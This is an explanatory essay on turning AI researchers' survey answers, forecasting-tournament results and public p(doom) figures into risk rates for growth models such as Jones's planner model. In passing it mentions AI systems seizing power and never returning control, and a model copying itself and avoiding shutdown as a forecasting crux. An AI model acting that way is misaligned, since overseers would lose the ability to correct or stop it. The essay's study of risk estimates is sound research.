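# Turning Expert and Forecaster Estimates of AI Catastrophe into Risk Rates for Economic Models

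## What growth models need and what forecasts provide

Economists who study long-run growth have begun to weigh how much advanced artificial intelligence could raise incomes against the chance that it ends human life. "Advanced AI" here means systems that can do all, or nearly all, of the work people do, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI or high-level machine intelligence. Such systems might make output grow several times faster than it does now, because they could do research as well as routine work. Some of the people building them think they could also kill everyone. To include both possibilities in one calculation, an economist needs a numerical estimate of the risk. The available estimates come from surveys, forecasting tournaments and remarks to journalists, and few can be used without adjustment.

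### The planner's comparison

The usual device is a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses on behalf of everyone and adds up the welfare of people now and later. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gave this planner a simple choice. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposed that running advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year, against the 2% a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years. Each year of running it also brings some chance that humanity dies out. He set the welfare of the dead at zero, so the planner's sum comes down to one line:

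expected welfare = survival probability × welfare if humanity survives

The expected value of the future is multiplied by the chance of survival, so lowering that chance from 100% to 99% reduces the value of the whole future by 1%. This is a far larger loss than 1% of one year's income.

To compare that loss with extra growth, Jones used the value that economists put on a year of life, about $250,000 in the United States, or roughly six times yearly consumption per person. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% in every later year. If the risk is 1% a year, it also brings a 1% chance of losing all those later years, each worth six years' consumption. The expected loss for each later year is therefore 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the planner goes ahead. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% and the planner never switches the AI on.

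Even at 1%, the planner eventually stops, because a year of life becomes worth more as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, the planner stops after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold. By comparison, US income per person doubled over the past 40 years, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

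Raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% therefore cuts the period of AI use from 40 years to zero. Jones wrote that both values "are completely made up". He chose them to illustrate the trade-off, and they do that well, but judging which case is closer to the real world requires evidence from elsewhere.

An economist can postpone the search for a risk estimate by solving for the risk a planner would accept. In a second model, Jones solved for the cutoff risk, the probability of extinction above which the planner should refuse the technology. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise asked how much risk a planner would tolerate and how much the planner would pay to remove it. The modeller still needs an estimate of the actual risk to tell whether it lies above or below the cutoff.

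### Hazard, survival, cumulative probability and one-off risk

The 1% in Jones's example is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time, here a year, that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Forty years at 1% do not add up to a 40% risk, because each year's 1% applies only if humanity has survived the earlier years. The chance of surviving all 40 years is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so the total risk is about 33%.

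That 67% is the survival probability, the chance that the catastrophe has not happened by a given date. The other 33% is the cumulative probability, the chance that it has happened by that date. A cumulative probability means little without its date, because a constant hazard of 1% a year gives about 10% after ten years and about 63% after a century.

A one-off risk is a single probability of catastrophe attached to one event, such as the adoption of advanced AI, with no further risk afterwards. Jones's second model has this form, with a fixed probability that everyone dies on the day the planner adopts the technology.

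A one-off risk of 33% and a hazard of 1% a year give the same chance of survival at forty years, but different chances before and after. Under the hazard, people live through years of fast growth even if the catastrophe eventually comes. If the hazard never ends, the chance of survival falls to about 37% after 100 years and 13% after 200, while under the one-off risk it stays at 67%. Growiec and Prettner point out that any constant hazard, however small, makes extinction certain eventually. The expected wait is one divided by the hazard, so 100 years at 1% a year. Jones avoids this in his simple model because the planner can stop the AI, which also ends the hazard.

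### Who supplies the numbers, and for which event

AI researchers supply the largest set of estimates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues. They caution that their respondents are experts in AI but are not known to be unusually skilled at forecasting.

Superforecasters, by contrast, are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 of them and 89 domain experts, who specialized in AI or another field relevant to catastrophic risk, such as nuclear weapons or biology. Over four months the two groups forecast the same disasters and tried to persuade one another. In a summary she wrote with the institute, Rose Hadshar notes that there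 is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical subjects or distant dates.

Public figures also estimate the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, known as "p(doom)". Estimates from computer scientists range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy), according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reported.

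Estimates of AI catastrophe often refer to different events. Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans, which the 2022 tournament defined as a population below 5,000. A 10% catastrophe is an event that kills, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog essay about the exercise, notes that perhaps nothing in recorded history would count, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed around a fifth of humanity but took decades.

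The philosopher Toby Ord defined existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, but also futures in which people survive and their prospects are permanently and severely reduced, for instance because AI systems take over all important decisions and never return control. Such a future could arrive without a single death, and would then be neither an extinction nor a 10% catastrophe. A plague that killed a fifth of the world within five years would be a 10% catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

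Writers use "P(doom)" for more than one of these meanings. Growiec and Prettner say it typically means the probability of human extinction within the 21st century, but their formula for it also counts permanent disempowerment.

### Three figures side by side

Three numbers often cited in discussions of AI risk show how much the quantities can differ: AI researchers' "5%", the superforecasters' "0.38% by 2100" and Jones's "1% per year".

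| Figure | Event | Period | Condition | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, median AI researcher (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | None stated | None stated | Cumulative probability with no end date |
| 0.38%, median superforecaster (Hadshar) | Fewer than 5,000 people left, because of AI | From 2022 to 2100 | None, so futures without advanced AI count too | Cumulative probability |
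| 1% (Jones) | Everyone dies | Each year of use | Advanced AI is running and consumption grows by 10% a year | Hazard rate |

Jones's 1% is an annual rate, so it implies the highest risk of the three figures, even though the 5% is a larger number. A hazard of 1% a year from 2022 to 2100 would accumulate to more than 50%. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread evenly over the same years, is about 0.005% a year, roughly 200 times less than Jones's figure. The 5% has no annual equivalent unless a period is specified. It is about 0.05% a year over a century and about 0.5% a year over ten years.

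The 5% estimate is also becoming dated. A later survey of AI researchers, from December 2024, found a median estimate of 10% for extinction or lasting disempowerment, and its results appeared only in September 2026, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

This kind of confusion also appears in published work. Growiec and Prettner list the superforecasters' 0.38% in the same column as personal p(doom) figures from Hinton, Yudkowsky and the heads of AI companies. The tournament figure has a date and a precise definition of extinction, and most of the personal figures have neither. The paper's welfare results don't depend on the column, which is there to illustrate scenarios, but a modeller who copied a value from it would not know what the value measured.

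### What the modeller has to choose

Turning a forecast into a model parameter requires choosing the event, the condition the forecast assumes, the time horizon, whose answers to pool, and the form in which the risk enters the model.

The forecast event should match the loss in the growth model. In Jones's model, catastrophe reduces welfare to zero, so a probability of extinction fits. A probability that also covers disempowerment fits only if the modeller assumes that life under disempowerment is worth no more than death. The mismatch is larger still for a catastrophe defined as killing at least 10% of people, because up to 90% may survive. Jones notes that his planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and he grants that a planner who agreed with them might tolerate less risk.

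The cause of the event also matters. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which presents the tournament's results, reports that the median domain expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered disease. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI alone was 3%.

A model of AI-driven growth needs the risk conditional on advanced AI having arrived, but forecasts are often unconditional. Forecasters who give an unconditional chance of extinction by 2100 have already allowed for the possibility that advanced AI never arrives. Jones's hazard applies only once it has arrived and is raising consumption by 10% a year. A modeller who combines that growth with an unconditional forecast counts the full benefits of advanced AI but averages the risk over futures with and without it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting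 Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of a standing panel, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused 10% catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

Ordinary reporting can lose or change an estimate's time horizon, sometimes within one article. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance of extinction from AI above 10% "within the next decade", but the summary at the top of the article has "this decade". Ten per cent over ten years is about 1% a year, while 10% between September 2026 and the end of 2030 is more than 2% a year. With logarithmic utility, Jones's planner would run the AI for decades at the first rate and refuse it at the second. Hinton's estimates raise a similar problem. Growiec and Prettner list him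 at about 50%, and he told the BBC that 10% within a decade was reasonable. The two figures could be consistent if the larger one covers a longer period, but it has no stated horizon.

Pooling combines many estimates into one. The researchers whose median was 5% had a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high probabilities, so using the mean instead of the median roughly triples the input. A modeller also cannot count on forecasters to reach agreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that months of discussion and rewards for good arguments did not change the estimates of either the specialists or the superforecasters much. Track records do not yet favour either group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two did about equally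 well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

The last decision is whether to model the risk as a hazard or as a one-off. Jones's second model puts all the danger at the moment of adoption. Growiec and Prettner also allow it to come later, for example because an AI system that began with the right goals drifts away from them, or because its side effects build up unnoticed. Most forecasts can't be used to choose between these models, because they give a single total for the century, which carries no information about timing. The tournament is a partial exception, because its forecasters gave separate answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' medians for AI extinction were 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%, which places more than nine-tenths of the risk after 2050. Neither a constant hazard starting in 2022 nor a one-off risk on a single known date can reproduce that pattern.

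## What surveys of AI researchers ask and find

Economists who want an expert estimate of AI risk most often cite a survey that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016. Its best-known figure, a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction, comes from the third round, which Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023 among researchers who had published at six AI venues. Across several wordings of the extinction question, the median answer was 5% or 10% and the mean ranged from 9% to 19.4%.

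### Four wordings

Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to long-run effects on humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad (the example given was human extinction). Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, picked at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

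| Key words | Answers | Median | Mean | Horizon | Assumes advanced AI exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | "in the long run" | Yes |
| "future AI advances causing" extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | None | No |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | None | No |
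| "future AI advances causing" extinction or disempowerment "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | To 2123 | No |

Only the 100-year wording has an end date, but the 5% usually quoted comes from the general wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods points out that a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance over all time. This is correct, but it gives only a lower limit for the general wording.

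Adding the date lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4% but did not change the median. Researchers may expect almost all of the danger within a century, or many of them may have paid little attention to the period. The survey can't show which, because different people answered the two questions. The difference in means is also only about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

The answers about loss of control are harder to reconcile with the rest. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction (deliberate misuse is another), so its probability can't be higher than that of extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer for loss of control was twice as high, and the mean was three percentage points higher. No respondent saw both questions, so the inconsistency is between groups of respondents. The 2022 round had the same pattern, with medians of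 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for loss of control, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. Respondents probably find extinction easier to imagine when the question names a concrete mechanism.

The question about high-level machine intelligence has the opposite problem. It is the only one of the four that assumes very capable AI exists, as a growth model requires. That assumption should raise the estimated risk, as should the wording, since "extremely bad" is a looser category than extinction or disempowerment. Yet the question's mean answer was the lowest of the four, probably because respondents had to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, which left less for the worst one.

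None of the wordings separates extinction from disempowerment, so a modeller who needs a figure for extinction alone has to guess how the probability divides between the two. Because the medians are so close, Grace and colleagues suggest that most people who gave weight to "extremely bad" outcomes had one of these two in mind.

Other expert surveys ask about events far milder than either. In late 2025, 272 AI experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants answer in several rounds and see the group's views in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk to have a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and one severe hurricane can cause financial losses that large. Someone who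 saw only the words "AI experts", "catastrophic" and "more than 10%" could easily mistake the result for an estimate of extinction risk.

### Round answers and a long upper tail

People tend to answer questions like these in round numbers, which is probably why the medians are exactly 5% or 10%. The interquartile ranges that Grace and colleagues report are consistent with this. They are 19 percentage points for the general wording, as quartiles of 1% and 20% would give, and 29 for the loss-of-control wording, as quartiles of 1% and 30% would give.

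When answers cluster on a few round values, the median moves in jumps. It stays at about 5% as long as fewer than half of respondents give 10% or more, and then it doubles. Across the three direct questions, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%. A ten-point difference in that share is therefore enough to move the reported median from 5% to 10%, even though the two groups of respondents do not differ dramatically.

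A few high answers can pull the mean well above the median. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16.2%, and the 60% answer accounts for almost three-quarters of it. These invented answers happen to have the same median and mean as the survey's answers to the general question.

The real answers vary even more widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reexamined the 1,321 answers to the general wording and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. About one researcher in twenty therefore gave 70% or more, and their answers contribute at least 3.5 percentage points of the 16.2% mean.

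The mean is about three times the median for the general and 100-year wordings, and about twice the median for the loss-of-control wording and the question about high-level machine intelligence. The ratio is smaller for loss of control because the median is higher, at 10%. On the question about high-level machine intelligence, fewer people gave extreme answers, which lowers the mean, and only one respondent in ten put at least 25% on an extremely bad outcome.

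### The fourth round

The December 2024 survey, which found a median of 10%, was the fourth round of the same series. AI Impacts published it as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Invitations went to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, reports that the 10% was the median for the general question and that the mean was 18.3%. The three direct wordings together drew 1,489 answers, with a mean of 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% answered 10% or more, and 26% answered 25% or more.

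The median estimate doubled to 10% in fourteen months, but the mean rose by less than two points. The 2023 mean is about 16.6% when its three direct questions are pooled and weighted by their numbers of answers. The median jumped because answers cluster at round numbers and the share of respondents at 10% or above rose to just over half. Researchers did become somewhat more pessimistic, but an economist who doubled the risk in a model because of the new median would overstate the change.

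Respondents in 2024 also expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, giving it an even chance of arriving by 2042, compared with 2047 a year earlier. They expected the full automation of all occupations 56 years later, in 2098.

Even this round is old for this field. Its respondents answered before any of the 2025 and 2026 models came out, and the results were more than 18 months old when they were published.

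### Framing

The gap between 2042 and 2098 suggests that the answers are inconsistent, since a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably also do every job. In 2023 the gap was even larger, with medians of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it. The two sets of questions also differed in that respondents asked about occupations had to think about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs first, which may have made automation seem harder.

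Changing only the format of the question also moved the dates. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within set numbers of years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they combined the two with equal weight. An AI arrival date used in a model therefore depends partly on that weighting.

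In the most extreme example, which Grace and colleagues cite from Karger and others, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question format. Their estimates were far lower when the question included example odds of other rare events. AI researchers might be less sensitive to this because of their quantitative training. Grace and colleagues also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, which they take as a reason to doubt that adding examples would drastically lower researchers' answers. Still, the AI Impacts surveys did not give respondents the odds of comparable events to help them choose between probabilities such as one in a thousand and one in a million, and without that scale a person will easily write down 1% or 5% to mean "unlikely".

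### Who replied

In 2023, 15% of the people with working email addresses took part. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

Low response rates are common in large expert surveys, but they mean that the average answer could be far from the average for everyone invited. Suppose the 15% who replied in 2023 had a mean of 16.2%, and the other 85% would have had a mean of 5%. The mean for everyone would then be about 6.7%. The published figures don't indicate that people who didn't reply are that much less worried, but the response rate doesn't rule it out.

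A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post with the main results, argued that the survey probably overrepresents researchers who worry about AI risks. Many AI researchers aren't much concerned, the commenter wrote, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently from those who did. Grace and colleagues had tried to limit such bias by describing the survey vaguely in the invitations, so that people could not decide whether to take part based on its subject, and by offering $50 after a pilot showed that payment brought in more replies. They also checked some questions for response bias and found none that would change the results much. These steps weaken the objection without removing it, because researchers who ignore all such emails may differ in unmeasured ways from those who answer them.

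According to Portfolio, the survey's team thinks the sample probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the names come. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the average. Some company researchers give very high estimates in public, but they may not be typical, since they are the ones journalists quote.

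### How much the sample matters

In a study at Harvard, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question to a different group, the audience of a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, gave the talk. Eighty-nine people answered the question both before and after the event.

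Before Soares spoke, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. Afterwards, the median was between 60% and 80%, and the mean was 56.9%. The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%.

Several things contributed to that difference. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title. They also had to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which makes the answer a conditional probability and pushes it up. And they picked from seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%", whereas the AI researchers could enter any number. Kestin and Soares coded the lowest range as 2.5%, so even an audience member who thought the risk was one in a million counted as 2.5%. The reported median could only move from one range to the next, so it rose by 20 points during the evening while the mean rose by about six.

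The study is weak evidence about AI, but it helps with the question of why informed people disagree. Participants who had heard only a little about the topic raised their estimates by 12 points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, but the group is too small to support a conclusion. Before the event, familiarity with the arguments was not significantly correlated with participants' answers.

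Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* looked for the causes of disagreement among AI experts. Many of his respondents were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. This makes a large survey such as AI Impacts' harder to interpret, since an expert in training neural networks may be giving only a first impression of extinction risk. Better-informed answers aren't necessarily more accurate, though. People who find the arguments convincing are more likely to keep reading about them, so knowledge of AI safety and high estimates can go together even if the arguments are bad.

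The same problem affects surveys of specialists in AI safety. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, surveyed participants, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. People mostly choose that career because they already think the danger is serious. The 59 know the arguments far better than a typical conference author does, but a high average estimate from them would partly reflect who goes into the field.

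### What individuals mean by their p(doom)

Statements by named people usually give even less information than survey answers. Four statements that journalists and researchers repeated in September and October 2026 show the range.

Evan Hubinger gave both an event and a time horizon for his estimate of more than 10% within the next decade, though the number is only a lower limit. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spoke of at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His estimate sounds the same as Hubinger's but has no time horizon. If Nanda meant the whole century, the two estimates could imply annual risks that differ by a factor of seven or more.

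Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, again without giving a time period. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. His unconditional estimate could be far lower. For example, if he saw a 50% chance of a slowdown and believed it would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 35%.

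An economist who put 10%, 10%, 50% and 70% into a spreadsheet would be mixing two lower limits, two figures without dates and one conditional probability. The event being estimated can also vary. Someone who gives a 30% chance that AI systems seize power, and thinks that one in three such takeovers would kill everyone, has a p(doom) of 30% if "doom" means takeover and 10% if it means extinction.

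These individuals are also not a random sample of their profession. Irving and Nanda spoke in video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that approached people through its own contacts. SMARTmania reports that Palisade acknowledges that, as a result, people with something to say were more likely to agree and members of safety teams are overrepresented. The estimates may be sincere and well considered, but their average would depend as much on who Palisade's contacts were as on expert opinion.

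### The same question to 241 language models

In November 2026, Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, put AI Impacts' general question, word for word, to 241 large language models from 33 developers. He asked it five times at each setting a model offered. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the human researchers.

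The models' 241 answers are not independent judgements, so the standard error of the mean, about 0.3 points, makes the result look more precise than it is. Developers train the models on much of the same text, which may include the AI Impacts question and the published answers to it, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the developers' later training. Ten per cent is also the round number that many human respondents choose.

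More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the cheapest end of the price range to 13.2% at the most expensive. Newer models agreed with one another more closely but did not give higher estimates. Kauk leaves open the possibility that capable models draw on some knowledge of what AI systems can do, but shared training data would explain the agreement just as well. The experiment does show that a modeller who asks a chatbot will probably get a figure close to 10%, which will suggest a consensus that the researchers who answered the original survey don't have.

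## Forecasting tournaments and the gap between experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Rather than just give a number, its 169 participants had to write down their reasons, argue with each other and revise their forecasts, and the institute paid those who did this well. Unlike most surveys of AI researchers, the tournament produced forecasts with dates and an exact definition of extinction. Even so, the AI experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ended up about eight times the superforecasters'.

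### The 2022 tournament

Ordinary forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, which can't be checked for decades when the question is about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had noted a few months earlier, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of other experts and superforecasters, with the highest scores going to the closest predictions. Separate prizes went to people who wrote good explanations.

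The tournament had four stages, in which participants refined their own forecasts with the help of a team. Experts and superforecasters did not exchange views until late. One participant recalled that by then they had been forecasting for months and no longer had to post in the forum. Another remembered a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames.

Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers are probably swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. According to a passage from the full report, quoted by a reader under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, there were 80 experts, of whom 32 specialized in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general. The "domain experts" on AI questions therefore number only about 30.

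| Event caused by AI | Group (number answering) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 10% catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

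The relative gap between experts and superforecasters shrinks as the date moves further away. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', compared with 37 times for 2050 and about eight times for 2100. So at least part of the disagreement is about when the danger comes.

The groups differed mainly on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and much less on how deadly it would be. Dividing each group's 2100 median for extinction by its 2100 median for a 10% catastrophe gives 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any individual believes, but it suggests that both groups expected most such disasters to leave survivors.

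Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI one (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters gave nuclear risk more than AI only once, after the tournament, when they had to divide an imaginary $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks.

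Small probabilities are hard to state consistently. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and non-human causes add up to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from all causes was 1%. This is not strictly a contradiction, because medians don't have to add up and the list omits some causes. Still, an economist who takes 0.38% as an input should not treat the second digit as meaningful. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger, the institute's research director, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He also recalled the AI extinction figures as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, which are actually the medians for extinction from any cause.

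### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project in which people from the two sides worked together to find out why they disagreed, a method called adversarial collaboration. The institute picked 11 people who thought AI very dangerous and 11 who did not. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because the institute chose people for their disagreement, neither group's median is an estimate of what experts or forecasters in general believe.

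Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and talked online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, a broader category than extinction. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the arguments they heard during the project were not what changed their forecasts.

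One possible explanation for the disagreement was that the groups had not listened to or understood each other. The institute found moderate evidence against this, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. In the interview, Karger doubted that spending 1,000 hours instead of 50 to 100 would have produced agreement.

Another possible explanation was that the two sides expected different things in the next few years. If so, events by 2030 would show who was right. Participants spent much of their time looking for "cruxes", questions that would resolve soon and whose answers would shift people's views about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance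 and said that if it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Weighted by its 1% chance, that increase adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to their expected estimate. The institute calculated that one of the top cruxes would close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair of participants.

The two groups agreed on much about the more distant future. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking (90% among sceptics, 88% among the concerned). They also gave similar answers (30% among sceptics, 40% among the concerned) when the institute asked about the next thousand years and widened the event to include extinction, a collapse in population or a severe fall in human well-being. But the concerned group put most of its probability before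 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole millennium. The median forecast for the year in which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

A growth model gives very different results for these two beliefs, because several generations could enjoy the extra consumption before most of the danger arrives if the sceptics are right, while the danger comes at about the same time as the growth if the concerned group is right. The thousand-year figures can't go straight into a model like Jones's because they include futures in which billions of people are alive but badly off.

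### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament closed in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. For more recent forecasts, the institute has a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in June 2025. Its members are more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

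In the ninth round of questions, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of an AI-caused 10% catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert, AI-caused 10% catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
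|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel's experts' unconditional forecast should fall between the two rows, at 2% to 10% by 2100. The tournament's AI experts gave an unconditional forecast of 12%. It is surprising that the earlier group was more worried, since the panel answered four years later, after AI had improved faster than most people expected. The most likely reason is that the panel covers a wide range of professions, while the tournament drew many of its experts from circles that already worried about existential risk.

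The institute's written summary gives only the experts' medians for this question, but it includes both groups' answers on a much smaller event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters evidently think AI can cause harm, and their low figures in the tournament were for unprecedented events.

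Forecasters in the same round disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a 10% catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Some forecasters thought AI would become so entangled with war, disease and everything else that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. They would count as "caused by AI" much of the risk that others would list under war or pandemics.

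### Predicted votes reported as probabilities

To combine the 2% and the 10% into one number, a modeller needs the probability of each scenario. The institute seemed to have published these probabilities already. In its results from the panel's first three rounds, it reported that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and 28% to slow progress, leaving 49% for a middle scenario.

In November 2025, readers of the report pointed out that the experts had not answered that question. The institute had asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest to reality in December 2030. The organisers can settle such a question by polling the panel, even if reality matches none of the scenarios exactly. But the experts' answers are predicted shares of votes, not probabilities.

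Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance of an unmistakable AI revolution, in which case every panellist would vote "rapid", and that otherwise nobody would. Her expected vote share for "rapid" is 23%. Suppose another is certain that 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will vote "rapid". He also answers 23%, although he sees no chance that most of the panel will vote that way. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. A reader can't tell from the answers which of the two views an expert holds.

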